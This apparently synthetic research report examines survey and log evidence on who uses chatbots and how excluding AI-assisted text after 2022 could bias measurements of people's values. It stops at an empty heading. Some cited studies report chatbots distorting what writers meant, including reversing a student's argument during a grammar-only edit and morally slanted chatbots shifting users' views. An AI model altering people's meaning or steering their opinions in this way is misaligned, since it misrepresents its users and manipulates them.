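# Who Uses Generative AI, and Whose Writing Is Missing from Human-Only Text After 2022

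## What human-only text is and how it can leave people out

A human-only corpus is a collection of texts that can be verified as written without generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text or other content on request. There are proposals to use such a corpus to measure people's current values, meaning general priorities such as tradition, achievement or care for others, as distinct from opinions about AI. But people differ in how much they use chatbots, so filtering out AI text may remove more of some people's writing than of others', and the values measured from the remaining text may not represent the whole population.

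In this report, text is AI-assisted if generative AI drafted or substantially rewrote it; spell-checking alone does not count. Text is unassisted if a person wrote it without generative AI, even if that person uses AI for other things. Verification is any procedure for deciding whether a text counts as unassisted, such as a record of the writing process, supervised writing, the author's own declaration, or an AI-text detector. A detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote or rewrote it.

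### Why keep AI out

The simplest source of text without AI is old text. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, liken data from before 2022 to low-background steel, which predates the first nuclear explosions and which makers of nuclear and medical sensors came to need. (Even this source leaks a little, since anyone can change a file's date stamp.)

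Text from 2021 can't show whether people's values have changed since 2022, for example whether they now care more about security or less about tradition. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models what might happen when an AI system works from outdated preferences. In the model, a user trusts an assistant that closely fits their past preferences and so relies on it more, and its growing influence holds them to the preferences it first learnt. Because this result comes from a model, it shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

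Newer writing is current, but some of it reflects a chatbot's habits as well as a person's views. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. A chatbot then produced its own version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Readers who did not know which version was which judged the two differently on all 29 measures. The AI versions made the writers seem more confident, friendlier, less angry and more extreme in their opinions. The writers edited the chatbot's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

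In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found movement towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 people in the United States to write on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a chatbot than among people who had no access to one. The heavy users chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so part of that gap may come from existing differences between the two groups. The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because Röttger's writers had rated their agreement before the chatbot wrote anything, whereas some of Abdulhai's heavy users may have given the chatbot the question before settling on an answer.

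Both experiments concern opinions. An experiment by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, summarised in *Whose Values?* (2025), comes closer to values. Chatbots rewrote constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads, and human annotators found fewer conservative values and more benevolence and universalism in the rewritten versions. A researcher who averaged such comments could wrongly conclude that the public had grown kinder. This error is called contamination bias, and it arises when AI-assisted texts stay in a corpus and AI has changed what they express.

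Some compilers have given up rather than filter out generated text. Wordfreq, a program that tracked word use in more than 40 languages, no longer receives updates because its creators believed generated spam had made the project useless, 404 Media reported.

Other arguments for human-only text come from AI training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again, which entrenches existing values. Burden and colleagues worry about model collapse, the decay of models trained on other models' output. In their example, 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on such a sample writes only about blue hats, and after enough rounds red hats disappear from the record. Schaeffer, Kazdan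 and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular account of model collapse misreads the evidence, and they count eight distinct and sometimes conflicting definitions of the term in the research. Even if they are right, the case for a human-only corpus of values still holds, because it depends only on AI help changing what a text expresses.

Chatbots' answers are no substitute for people's own. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models' answers with World Values Survey responses in four countries, and over 94% of the models' answers differed statistically from the human ones.

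Filtering out AI-assisted text can still leave AI influence in the text that remains. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had briefly talked to a chatbot reused its words and meaning in advice they then wrote themselves. Their reported values also leaned more towards self-enhancement and openness to change, but only until the next task. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes chatbots with a built-in moral leaning that shifted participants' own inclinations and, according to a statistical mediation analysis, their views on policies such as abortion. Filtering also discards some real information about the people who used AI to write. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), most of the expected links between wording and the writer's moral values survived when Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrote people's texts, although several of those links were weak.

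### How a value comes out of text

The basic procedure is to collect texts, score each one for a value, and average the scores. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) did this with Reddit posts and comments from January to August 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten values, which includes tradition, security, achievement and benevolence.

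They first dropped texts with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes. One classifier then estimated the probability that a text expresses a given value. If that probability exceeded 0.5, a second classifier estimated whether the text was for or against the value. A forum's score for the presence of tradition is the plain average of the first classifier's output over its posts, and its stance on tradition is the average of the second's output over the posts that express it.

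A researcher can also train a language model on the texts and then question the model. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to online news, television or radio. The models' answers helped to predict how people who consumed those media answered national surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The averaging happens inside the model, and whoever supplied more of the text is likely to influence the result more.

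Either way, the result describes the people who wrote the texts. Borenstein and colleagues' scores for tradition agreed fairly well with surveys across US states (a correlation of 0.55 with conservative ideology and 0.63 with religiosity). But across 32 countries, their scores for the ten values had almost no correlation with questionnaire results (−0.03 on average). The researchers suggest that Reddit users may differ from survey respondents, or that people express themselves differently online. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so AI filtering cannot explain the mismatch.

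### Three selections

Three selections determine whose writing enters a human-only corpus: who writes publicly at all, who writes a given text without AI, and whose unassisted text can be verified as such. As invented examples, Ruth is a retiree who writes letters to her local newspaper, Tomas is a student who drafts with a chatbot, and Hana is a civil servant whose department bars staff from using one.

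All three write publicly, unlike most of their neighbours. Ruth's letters to the editor can enter the corpus, but not her letters to her sister. Tomas has a blog and comments on a football forum. Hana publishes more than either of them, but she writes on behalf of her department, so a score for a planning notice probably reflects the department's priorities more than hers.

The second selection removes none of Ruth's writing. It removes the blog posts the chatbot drafted for Tomas but keeps the forum comments he types himself. It keeps Hana's official writing if she obeys the rule, but removes the residents' newsletter she puts together at home with a chatbot.

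The filter removes individual texts, so an author disappears only if their entire public output goes through a chatbot. If Tomas published ten texts and the chatbot drafted six of them, four remain. He then counts for less in a plain average over texts, but he counts as much as Ruth if the researcher averages within each author first and then across authors. Even with equal weight, he may look like a somewhat different person, because the remaining texts are about football and he wrote about his family and his plans in the blog posts that were removed.

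Verification can then undo some of this. Ruth has no record of how she wrote her letters. A detector may pass them, or it may wrongly class one as AI-assisted (a false positive). If the compiler requires a log of the writing process, all her letters are excluded, even though she has never used a chatbot. Tomas may have better evidence if his university has him write some essays under supervision or in software that records every edit. The ban in Hana's department is some evidence that she wrote without AI, but its strength depends on how well staff follow it.

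### Where to draw the line

Chatbots can help with writing to different degrees. Students in *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) described five roles for AI in their messages: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. The corrector checks spelling and grammar, and the deliberator works out what to say and writes it. Somewhere between those two roles, the student goes from writing the message to reviewing it. The academics in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) put the boundary at about the same place. They considered it legitimate to use AI to refine language or translate, and were more sceptical of using it for first drafts, though one would accept this in some contexts.

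The definition of human-only text affects a great deal of writing. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations with the chatbot. According to a summary by United Nations University, users asked it to modify, edit or translate their own text in two-thirds of the writing requests. Most of that writing would remain in a corpus that excludes only text drafted from scratch by a chatbot, but all of it would be lost if the corpus excluded every text a chatbot has touched.

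*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven definitions of AI-generated text and shows that the same text can count as AI-generated under one but not another. One definition labels a whole document as AI-generated once the share of AI-written words reaches a threshold. Words that the AI only corrected belong to a "mixed" class and do not count towards this share. If a chatbot wrote 120 words of a 400-word letter, the share is 30%, so a 20% threshold would remove the letter from a human-only collection and a 50% threshold would keep it. A definition applied sentence by sentence would remove only the chatbot's sentences.

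Translation is the hardest case. A migrant who writes in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate the text into English supplies all of the ideas but none of the English words. It is debatable whether this counts as a substantial rewrite. If it does, many people who write in a second language would be left out of the corpus.

The method used to check a text may determine whether it counts as human-only, regardless of the rule. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on human reviews of scientific papers. After edits with the grammar tool Grammarly, the detector classed 89 of the reviews as human and the rest as mixed. In a test that used translation to imitate reviewers writing in German, Chinese or Japanese, the detector classed some human reviews as fully AI.

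If human-only text is defined loosely enough to allow some AI help, it can include writing that AI has distorted. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the average distortion, on scales from 0 to 100, was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only a numerical rating to work from and 10.2 when it had bullet points. Lighter help distorted less but did not eliminate the problem. When the chatbot had the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 for a request to improve the text and 4.8 for a request to rewrite it. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example in which a model told to correct only the grammar reversed a student's point about self-driving cars. The student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, and the model changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

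### When removal changes the answer

Losing text skews a measurement only if the filter removes different groups' texts at different rates and those groups also differ in the value being measured. If the filter removed half of everyone's writing at random, the average would be noisier but not systematically higher or lower. If it removed most of the writing by Tomas's generation and little by Ruth's, but the two generations cared equally about tradition, the score for tradition would not shift either. When both conditions hold, the result is selection bias, the error that arises when the remaining texts come from people whose values differ from those of the whole population. Its size depends on how much the groups differ in removal rates and in values.

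The groups left out can also differ in ways other than age. Suppose students who draft with chatbots care more about achievement than students who do not. Giving extra weight to the young authors who remain in the corpus would restore young people's share of it, but students who care more about achievement would still be underrepresented.

The claim under test is that human-only text over-represents authors who are older, who have less exposure to technology, or whose professions limit their use of AI. Each of these three claims could be true without the others.

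The claim about age holds only if older people use chatbots less for writing that becomes public and their texts pass verification about as often as younger people's. Missing records like Ruth's could make the second condition fail. Whether older people are over-represented also depends on the baseline. If a mostly young forum loses more of its young authors' texts, the remaining authors may still be younger than the country as a whole. Older members would then be over-represented relative to the unfiltered forum but under-represented relative to the population, which is the comparison that matters for measuring a country's values.

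Exposure to technology is related to age but is a separate trait, since some retired people were programmers and some young people rarely go online. A larger share of the writing by people with little exposure probably survives the second selection. But these people may also write less in public, in which case the first selection underrepresents them.

Professional constraint, meaning rules against using chatbots at work, can keep the writing of people who are neither old nor wary of technology, such as Hana, in human-only text. Chatterji and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT for work is more common among educated users in highly paid professional occupations, so the professions may include both people whose employers forbid chatbots and many of the people who use them most at work. Whether professionals as a whole gain or lose from the filter depends on how many work under a ban and how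 many of those comply. Much of the writing that bans keep in human-only text will be official prose like Hana's planning notices.

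## Population surveys of who uses chatbots

Older people can only be over-represented in human-only text if they use chatbots less than younger people do. The most recent large US survey of chatbot use by age is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), for which the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew finds its respondents by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so this is a probability sample, drawn at random from the population rather than from volunteers.

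When asked whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49% of adults said yes. The share was 66% at ages 18–29, 61% at 30–49, 42% at 50–64 and 23% at 65 and over. Among all adults, 24% use one every day.

### Whether the age gap is closing

Pew Research Center has asked about ChatGPT in particular since 2023. The last two columns compare the youngest group with the oldest.

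| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 |

In 2023, people under 30 were about eight times as likely to use ChatGPT as people 65 or over, and by 2026 they were about three times as likely. But the gap between the two groups in percentage points is wider than it was in 2023, though it shrank by six points in the last year.

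That last narrowing may not be real. Pew's margins of error in 2026 were 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.0 for those 65 and over, so chance could account for a six-point change between two surveys. Pew also changed its question. Until 2025 it asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" only of people who had heard at least a little about it, and counted everyone else as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone which of several chatbots they ever use. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes to the old question and might say no to the new one, which would lower the figures. Dropping the screening question could raise them a little. It's unclear which effect is larger, or whether the two affect all ages equally.

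The question wording also changed for the figures on chatbots of any kind. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), use rose from 55% to 66% among the youngest adults between 2024 and 2026, and from 12% to 23% among the oldest. The gap between the two groups was 43 points in both years.

A human-only corpus keeps what people write without AI, so comparing the shares of non-users in each age group measures its imbalance better than the gap in points or the ratio of users. A crude filter would keep everything by people who don't use ChatGPT and nothing by people who do. In 2023 it would have kept 96 of every 100 people aged 65 and over and 67 of every 100 under 30, making an older person 1.4 times as likely to remain. On the 2026 figures it would keep 81 and 39, making an older person 2.1 times as likely to remain. The imbalance grew even though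 use rose proportionally faster among older people. Most users presumably still write some things themselves, so 2.1 probably overstates the imbalance.

Chatbot use now falls steeply only after about age 50. People in their thirties and forties are nearly as likely as people in their twenties to use a chatbot, and about as likely to use one daily (34% against 31%, a difference within the margin of error). If the filter removes more writing from groups that use chatbots more, it will reduce the amount of writing by most people of working age, and writing by 45-year-olds will be about as scarce as writing by 25-year-olds.

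Gottfried and colleagues report that about two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while about a fifth thought they were at least somewhat likely to.

### Education, income, race and gender

Pew's 2026 report has no breakdown by education, so the latest US figures are from 2025. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) covers a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March of that year. Having a bachelor's degree seems to matter more than having a postgraduate degree as well. In the survey, 52% of people with a postgraduate degree and 51% of those with only a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of those with some college education and 18% of those with a high school education or less.

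In the least educated group, 82% had never used ChatGPT, compared with 48% of postgraduates. This difference alone would tilt human-only text towards people with less education, though they may also write less in public.

Chatbot use also rose with income in the 2026 survey, from 41% of lower-income adults to 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults. Among English-speaking Asian adults, 70% used chatbots, compared with 49% of Hispanic adults, 49% of Black adults and 46% of White adults. Gottfried and colleagues report that the higher use among Asian Americans remains after adjusting for gender, age, income and education. The other US figures above are unadjusted, so part of the education gap may reflect age, since older Americans are less likely to have degrees.

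The gender gap in overall use has nearly closed. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot, but by 2026 the shares were 50% of men and 47% of women. Men still use chatbots more often, and 27% of men do so daily, compared with 20% of women. If frequent users have chatbots write more of their text, a filter that removes AI-written text would still remove somewhat more of men's writing than women's.

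### Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, ran a much larger survey a year earlier. Its *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16–74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before they answered. Most respondents answered in the second quarter of 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) reports about 330,000 respondents and gives the question's wording, which covers tools used "to create content" such as text, images, programming code or videos. That is closer than Pew's question to what a text filter would screen for, but it may miss people who only ask a chatbot questions and don't think of the answers as content.

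Use fell steadily with age, from 64% at 16–24 to 7% at 65–74. The survey excluded people over 74, whose use is probably lower still. Pew found 23% among Americans 65 and over, but it asked the following year and didn't limit its question to a three-month period, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how far older Europeans lag behind older Americans.

Use was 49% among people with a high level of education, 26% among those with a medium level and 22% among those with a low level. The difference between medium and low is surprisingly small compared with Pew's figures, likely because the low-education group includes teenagers who haven't finished school, who are among the heaviest users. If so, 22% is too high for adults whose education ended early, and the gap between them and graduates is wider than 27 points.

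The same thing could explain an exception in Ireland. *As AI use surges across the EU*, a Euronews article by Trindade Pereira and Dumitru, reports that Ireland was the only one of 25 EU countries where people with little education used AI tools the most, and that students were the top users in all 25. These findings should be read with some caution because they may have a different base from Eurostat's. The article's list of leading countries includes Greece, which is missing from Eurostat's own list. In other exceptions the article reports, women used the tools more than men in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia, and the poorest households were the heaviest users in Belgium and Slovakia. Across the EU, Eurostat found that 35% of men and 30% of women used generative AI.

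Usage differs about as much between countries as between educational groups. Within the EU, it ranges from 18% in Romania, 20% in Italy and 23% in Bulgaria to 46% in Finland, 47% in Estonia and Malta, and 48% in Denmark. Norway, outside the EU, reached 56%. For a study of Danish values alone, Denmark's high average matters less than the differences among Danes, but it matters more when a researcher compares countries. If a researcher filters Danish and Romanian text to find out whether Romanians care more about tradition than Danes do, the Danish collection would probably lose far more writing, and what is left might lean further towards older people. Some of the difference between the two scores could therefore come from the filter.

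These figures cover only 2025, so they cannot yet show whether Europe's age gap is closing. Eurostat first asked about generative AI that year and plans to update its article in April 2027. In July 2026, the series at Our World in Data still ended with 2025.

The evidence above comes from rich countries. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite an international survey in which 71.4% of higher-education students had used ChatGPT by early 2024. Students don't represent the wider population well in countries where few people reach university. Company usage data cover more of the world but don't include non-users.

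### Occupation

A survey of Korean workers has the most detail on jobs. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15–64 in May and June 2025. They used an online panel and set quotas so that small occupations, such as farm workers and machine operators, had enough respondents. They then weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce.

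Use was concentrated among professionals, managers and office staff, and was much lower among service, sales and manual workers. It was also higher in occupations that score higher on an index of exposure to AI. This pattern counts against the claim that human-only text over-represents professionals, unless the effect of workplace bans outweighs it.

Suh and Oh also report age differences adjusted for education, income, hours, occupation, industry and several other traits, which the European and most of the US figures lack. After adjustment, workers in their twenties were still 31.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than workers in their fifties. The difference was 22.6 points for workers in their thirties and 13.8 for those in their forties. Workers aged 60 and over did not differ clearly from those in their fifties. Differences in jobs and education therefore don't fully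 explain the age gap in Korea.

Education has its own effect too. Compared with similar workers who had finished high school, graduates of four-year colleges were 12.8 points more likely to use generative AI, and people with doctorates 33.3 points more likely. Men were 6.7 points more likely than women. Income made no clear difference once the other traits were held constant, which suggests that richer Koreans use AI more because of their education and their kind of work. (Workers with less than a high-school education also appeared to use it more than high-school graduates, but those estimates are very uncertain.)

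US data show a similar pattern for education. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported on a September 2025 Pew survey of workers with 8,750 respondents. Among workers with a bachelor's degree or more, 28% did at least some of their work with AI, up from 20% a year before. Among workers with some college education or less, the share rose from 13% to 16%. The gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 12, and the ratio between their shares also grew. The ratio between age groups, by contrast, is shrinking.

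Contractor and Reyes summarise other surveys of workers. Two of them put the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI for work at between 36% and 45% in late 2024 and 2025. Use was highest in information services and technology, at 56–76%. One of these surveys found that workers aged 18–29 were twice as likely to use it at work as those aged 50–64. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41% of workers in occupations exposed to AI had adopted it.

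Generative AI use can vary widely within an age group. Contractor and Reyes surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. Overall, 82.5% used generative AI for academic purposes, but the share was 87.4% in the natural sciences, 59.5% in languages and 53.8% in literature. Non-users were more than three times as common among literature students as among natural science students (46.2% against 12.6%).

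So the young people who remain in a human-only corpus may be unusual for their age group, and giving their texts extra weight would not correct for that. Middlebury is one small college, and using AI for coursework differs from using it for a blog. But the gap is large, and literature students plausibly differ in their values from chemistry students.

### Using a chatbot to write

The figures so far count anyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose. Gottfried and colleagues asked about nine purposes, including medical advice, companionship and making images, but not about writing. Someone who uses a chatbot only to look up recipes counts as a user, even though all of that person's writing could pass the filter.

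For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) surveyed 647 Americans in November 2024 and asked about writing separately from chatbot use in general. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the previous two weeks, 72.0% had used a chatbot for some purpose, and 45.7% had used one to write or edit a message to another person. Only 13.6% had done so on at least seven of the 14 days. Even in this sample, where chatbot use was common, more than a third of chatbot users hadn't used one for messages.

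Education was more strongly linked to writing with chatbots than to using them in general. Participants with professional or doctoral degrees used chatbots on an average of 3.5 days out of 14, and those without a college degree on 3.3. For writing messages, the averages were 3.0 and 1.5 days. The first group has only 24 members, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but across the 646 participants who stated their education, those with more education tended to use chatbots more for messages. Income had no clear link with general use, but participants in households earning over $100,000 wrote messages with a chatbot on an average of 2.8 days, compared with 1.9 for those in households earning under $50,000.

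If this holds more widely, surveys of general use understate how disproportionately a filter would remove writing by educated and well-paid people. Age was only weakly correlated with both kinds of use (about −0.1), possibly because the oldest and least connected people don't sign up for Prolific. The average participant was 37.

An Italian survey found that the effect of age on chatbot use depends on the purpose. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. They advertised the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists and newspapers, so respondents selected themselves. Among respondents aged 18–34, the youngest group, 491 had used a chatbot in the past 12 months and 44 had not, odds of about 11 to 1. Among those aged 65 and over, 240 had used one and 152 had not,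 odds of about 1.6 to 1.

After adjusting for gender, region, income and education, the researchers estimated that the oldest group's odds of using a chatbot were 0.11 times those of the youngest. They then adjusted for experience with older language software (machine translation, voice assistants, writing assistants, transcription and text-to-speech). Each additional kind a person had used nearly doubled the odds of using a chatbot, but the oldest group's odds ratio rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. Old age and little exposure to technology are therefore each associated with non-use, but lack of exposure explains only a small part of the age gap.

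Among chatbot users, Savoldi and colleagues found that those aged 55 and over used chatbots less often than younger users to create content, which the questionnaire described as generating, editing or revising material. Users aged 65 and over used them more often to look up information. Older people are therefore less likely to write with a chatbot even when they use one, in addition to being less likely to use one at all.

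Pew's figures fit this, although Pew published shares of all adults, so the shares of users here are calculated by dividing by the share who use chatbots at all. Among adults 65 and over, 20% search for information with a chatbot and 23% use one at all, so about 87% of users that age search with one. Among users under 30, about 82% do. About 52% of users under 30 create or edit images and videos with a chatbot, compared with about 22% of users 65 and over. Making images isn't writing, but here too older users are at least as likely as younger ones to look things up and much less likely to make things.

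Rates of general chatbot use therefore probably understate the age imbalance in a human-only corpus. If the 23% of older Americans who use chatbots mostly ask questions, nearly all of that age group's writing is unassisted. The same may not be true of gender. In the Italian survey, women's odds of using a chatbot were 0.40 times men's, and women who did use one used it less often than men for most tasks. The exception was creating content, where the gap was small and could be due to chance.

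### How far to trust the answers

Totals depend heavily on the question. Suh and Oh's survey of Korean workers shows this clearly because the same people answered each version. Among them, 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of Korean workers who use AI. In the United States, about 21% of workers told Pew in September 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, and 38% of employed adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots for tasks at work. Use may have grown in those five months, but it is unlikely to have nearly doubled.

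How researchers recruit respondents can matter even more. Savoldi and colleagues found that 80% of their volunteer respondents had used a chatbot in the past 12 months. Eurostat's figure for Italy in the same year was 20%. Eurostat asked about only three months, but that can't account for a fourfold difference. Most of it probably comes from who answered, since graduates made up 69% of the volunteers and only about 15% of the Italian population. Weighting by age, gender and region barely changed the result (80.1%). Zhu and Molnar's 72% looks similarly high next to Pew's finding, three months earlier, that 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot. Volunteer samples like these can still be useful for comparing purposes among respondents, but not for estimating how many people in a country write with AI.

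Careful surveys give more consistent figures. A nationally representative survey by Bick and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Molnar, found that 39% of Americans aged 18–64 used generative AI in August 2024. Pew's figure of 33%, from the same month, includes people aged 65 and over, of whom 12% had used a chatbot. Excluding that group, which makes up a little over a fifth of US adults, raises Pew's figure to about 39%.

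Even in Pew's survey, only about 3% of the people Pew set out to reach answered, after accounting for refusals and dropouts at every stage, and 4,930 of the 5,119 respondents answered online. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. If people who agree to join a survey panel are also more willing to try a chatbot than similar people who refuse, the weights can't correct for that difference.

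People may also hide their use of AI because they expect to be judged for it. In Zhu and Molnar's study, each participant read an email from a fictional person called Alex and rated the impression Alex made. Participants who learned that a chatbot had written the whole message gave much worse ratings than those who learned that Alex had written it (−0.94 against 0.39, on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation). However, people may be more willing to admit using AI in an anonymous questionnaire than to a friend, and only 3% of non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of being judged as a major reason for not using chatbots.

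A student newspaper's survey at Middlebury found that 85.2% of students used AI in their classes, close to Contractor and Reyes's figure of 82.5%. They take this as a sign that their figure isn't badly inflated by who chose to respond. The similar results don't rule out concealment, because students who hid their use from one survey could have hidden it from the other.

Under-reporting would shrink the measured age gap even if users of every age did it at the same rate. If one in ten ChatGPT users denied using it, the true shares in 2026 would be about 68% for adults under 30 and 21% for those 65 and over, a gap of 47 points instead of the measured 42. If concealment is more common where a rule forbids AI, surveys will count too many non-users among students and among staff whose employers ban it. Hana, the civil servant whose department bars chatbots, has more reason to deny using one than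 Ruth, the retired letter-writer.

Other people may under-report their use unintentionally. Pew named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in its question, and someone who clicks a button in an email program to make a message sound more polite may not think of that as using one of them. Savoldi and colleagues counted writing assistants such as Grammarly separately from chatbots. Of the people who had used writing assistants, 20% had completely replaced them with chatbots and another 24% had partly done so. Most had not, and some current writing assistants can rewrite whole paragraphs.

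None of these surveys records what respondents publish, which is their largest gap. Tomas, the student with the blog, would answer yes to every question about use, but his answers wouldn't show that he types his football comments himself. In Pew's survey, 31% of chatbot users use one less than several times a week, so much of what they write may involve no AI. Zhu and Molnar's question about messages comes closest to covering published writing, but most messages are private and would never enter a corpus.

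The surveys also don't separate people who write in public from people who don't. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot and never publishes anything raises the rate of non-use in that age group but adds no text to the corpus. Pensioners who write in public may be more at ease with technology than others their age, and so may also use chatbots more. The 23% usage rate for Americans aged 65 and over could therefore be too low for the older people whose writing a corpus might contain.

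## Usage records from AI companies and household devices

Usage records, or logs, show how often people use a chatbot and for what, without relying on their memory as surveys do. Frequency matters because a filter for human-only text would remove almost nothing written by someone who opens ChatGPT twice a year, but could remove most of the writing of someone who drafts with it daily.

People whom surveys count as users can differ widely in how much they use generative AI. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people for their complete ChatGPT histories. A quarter of them had held 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had held at least 193. Use also grows with time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracked accounts opened since October 2025 and reported in *How ChatGPT adoption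 has expanded* (2026) that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A filter for human-only text could therefore remove more writing each year even if nobody new started using a chatbot.

### ChatGPT on home computers

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the longest record of private use in the United States. It uses browsing data from 2021 to 2024 collected by Comscore, a company that gives households free software or other rewards for letting it record everything they browse on their computers. The researchers dropped computers that belonged to employers and counted a household as having used ChatGPT once anyone had visited its website on the recorded computer. They weighted the households to match the age and income of American households with internet access.

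| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Youngest group | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle age group | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Oldest group | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide. The age gap grew from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points and the income gap from 4.9 to 7.0. But in both years the youngest households were about 2.3 times as likely as the oldest to have used ChatGPT, and high-income households went from being 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to 1.5 times. The poorest households don't fit the income pattern well, probably because many of them are students or recent graduates.

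By the end of 2024, 89% of the oldest households and 76% of the youngest had never used ChatGPT on the recorded computer. If a crude filter kept only non-users' writing, the oldest households would be about 1.2 times as likely to remain as the youngest. In Pew's February 2024 survey, the same ratio is about 1.6 for people aged 65 and over compared with people under 30.

Several features of the household data could explain the difference. The data exclude phones, which younger people may use more. They also classify each household by the age of its head, so if Tomas, the student who drafts with a chatbot, uses his parents' computer, his visits count as use by an older household. The age groups also differ from Pew's. The averages in the table imply that the oldest group contains roughly half of all households, so it must start well before 65.

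The totals are also lower than the survey's. About 12% of households had used ChatGPT by the second quarter of 2024, but 23% of adults told Pew in February 2024 that they had used it. Records from home computers evidently miss a large part of people's use.

### Habits from before ChatGPT

The browsing data start almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so they can show how later adopters browsed before it existed. Blank and colleagues had a language model list five activities for each of the 160,000 most visited websites and judge whether ChatGPT could perform or help with each one. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where at least four of the five activities qualified. Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet, the job site Indeed and Reddit all met that threshold. Facebook, Netflix and the video-streaming site Twitch scored zero.

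By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the least exposed third. Among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, exposure one standard deviation higher went with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of having used ChatGPT. That difference is modest next to the age gap, but weighting a corpus by age and income would not remove it. People who mostly watched videos and scrolled through social media before 2022 would still be over-represented, and people who spent their time looking things up or studying would be under-represented. The browsing data don't measure values, so they can't show whether the two groups' values differ.

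Reddit, the source of the posts that Borenstein and colleagues scored for values, is on the high-exposure side, and Facebook is on the low side. If frequent Reddit readers take up ChatGPT more often, a filter might also remove more of Reddit's posts than of Facebook's. The evidence is indirect, because the exposure score covers all of a household's browsing and people who read a site don't necessarily post on it.

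In the half-hour windows around ChatGPT visits, Blank and colleagues found mostly productive browsing, such as education, job hunting and research. The link with leisure browsing, which includes Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, was much weaker. So people may use a chatbot more often for coursework and job applications, which rarely become public, than for casual posts. This is a guess about writing, because the researchers could see which sites people visited but not what they typed there.

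They also estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of a household's browsing by about 30 percentage points. If adopters spent some of that extra time typing comments, they might now produce more unassisted text than before. But that is a huge effect for a website that took up only about 2.5% of adopters' browsing time at the end of 2024 (calculated from the average over all households), so it would be unwise to rely much on the estimate.

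### Age and gender in company records

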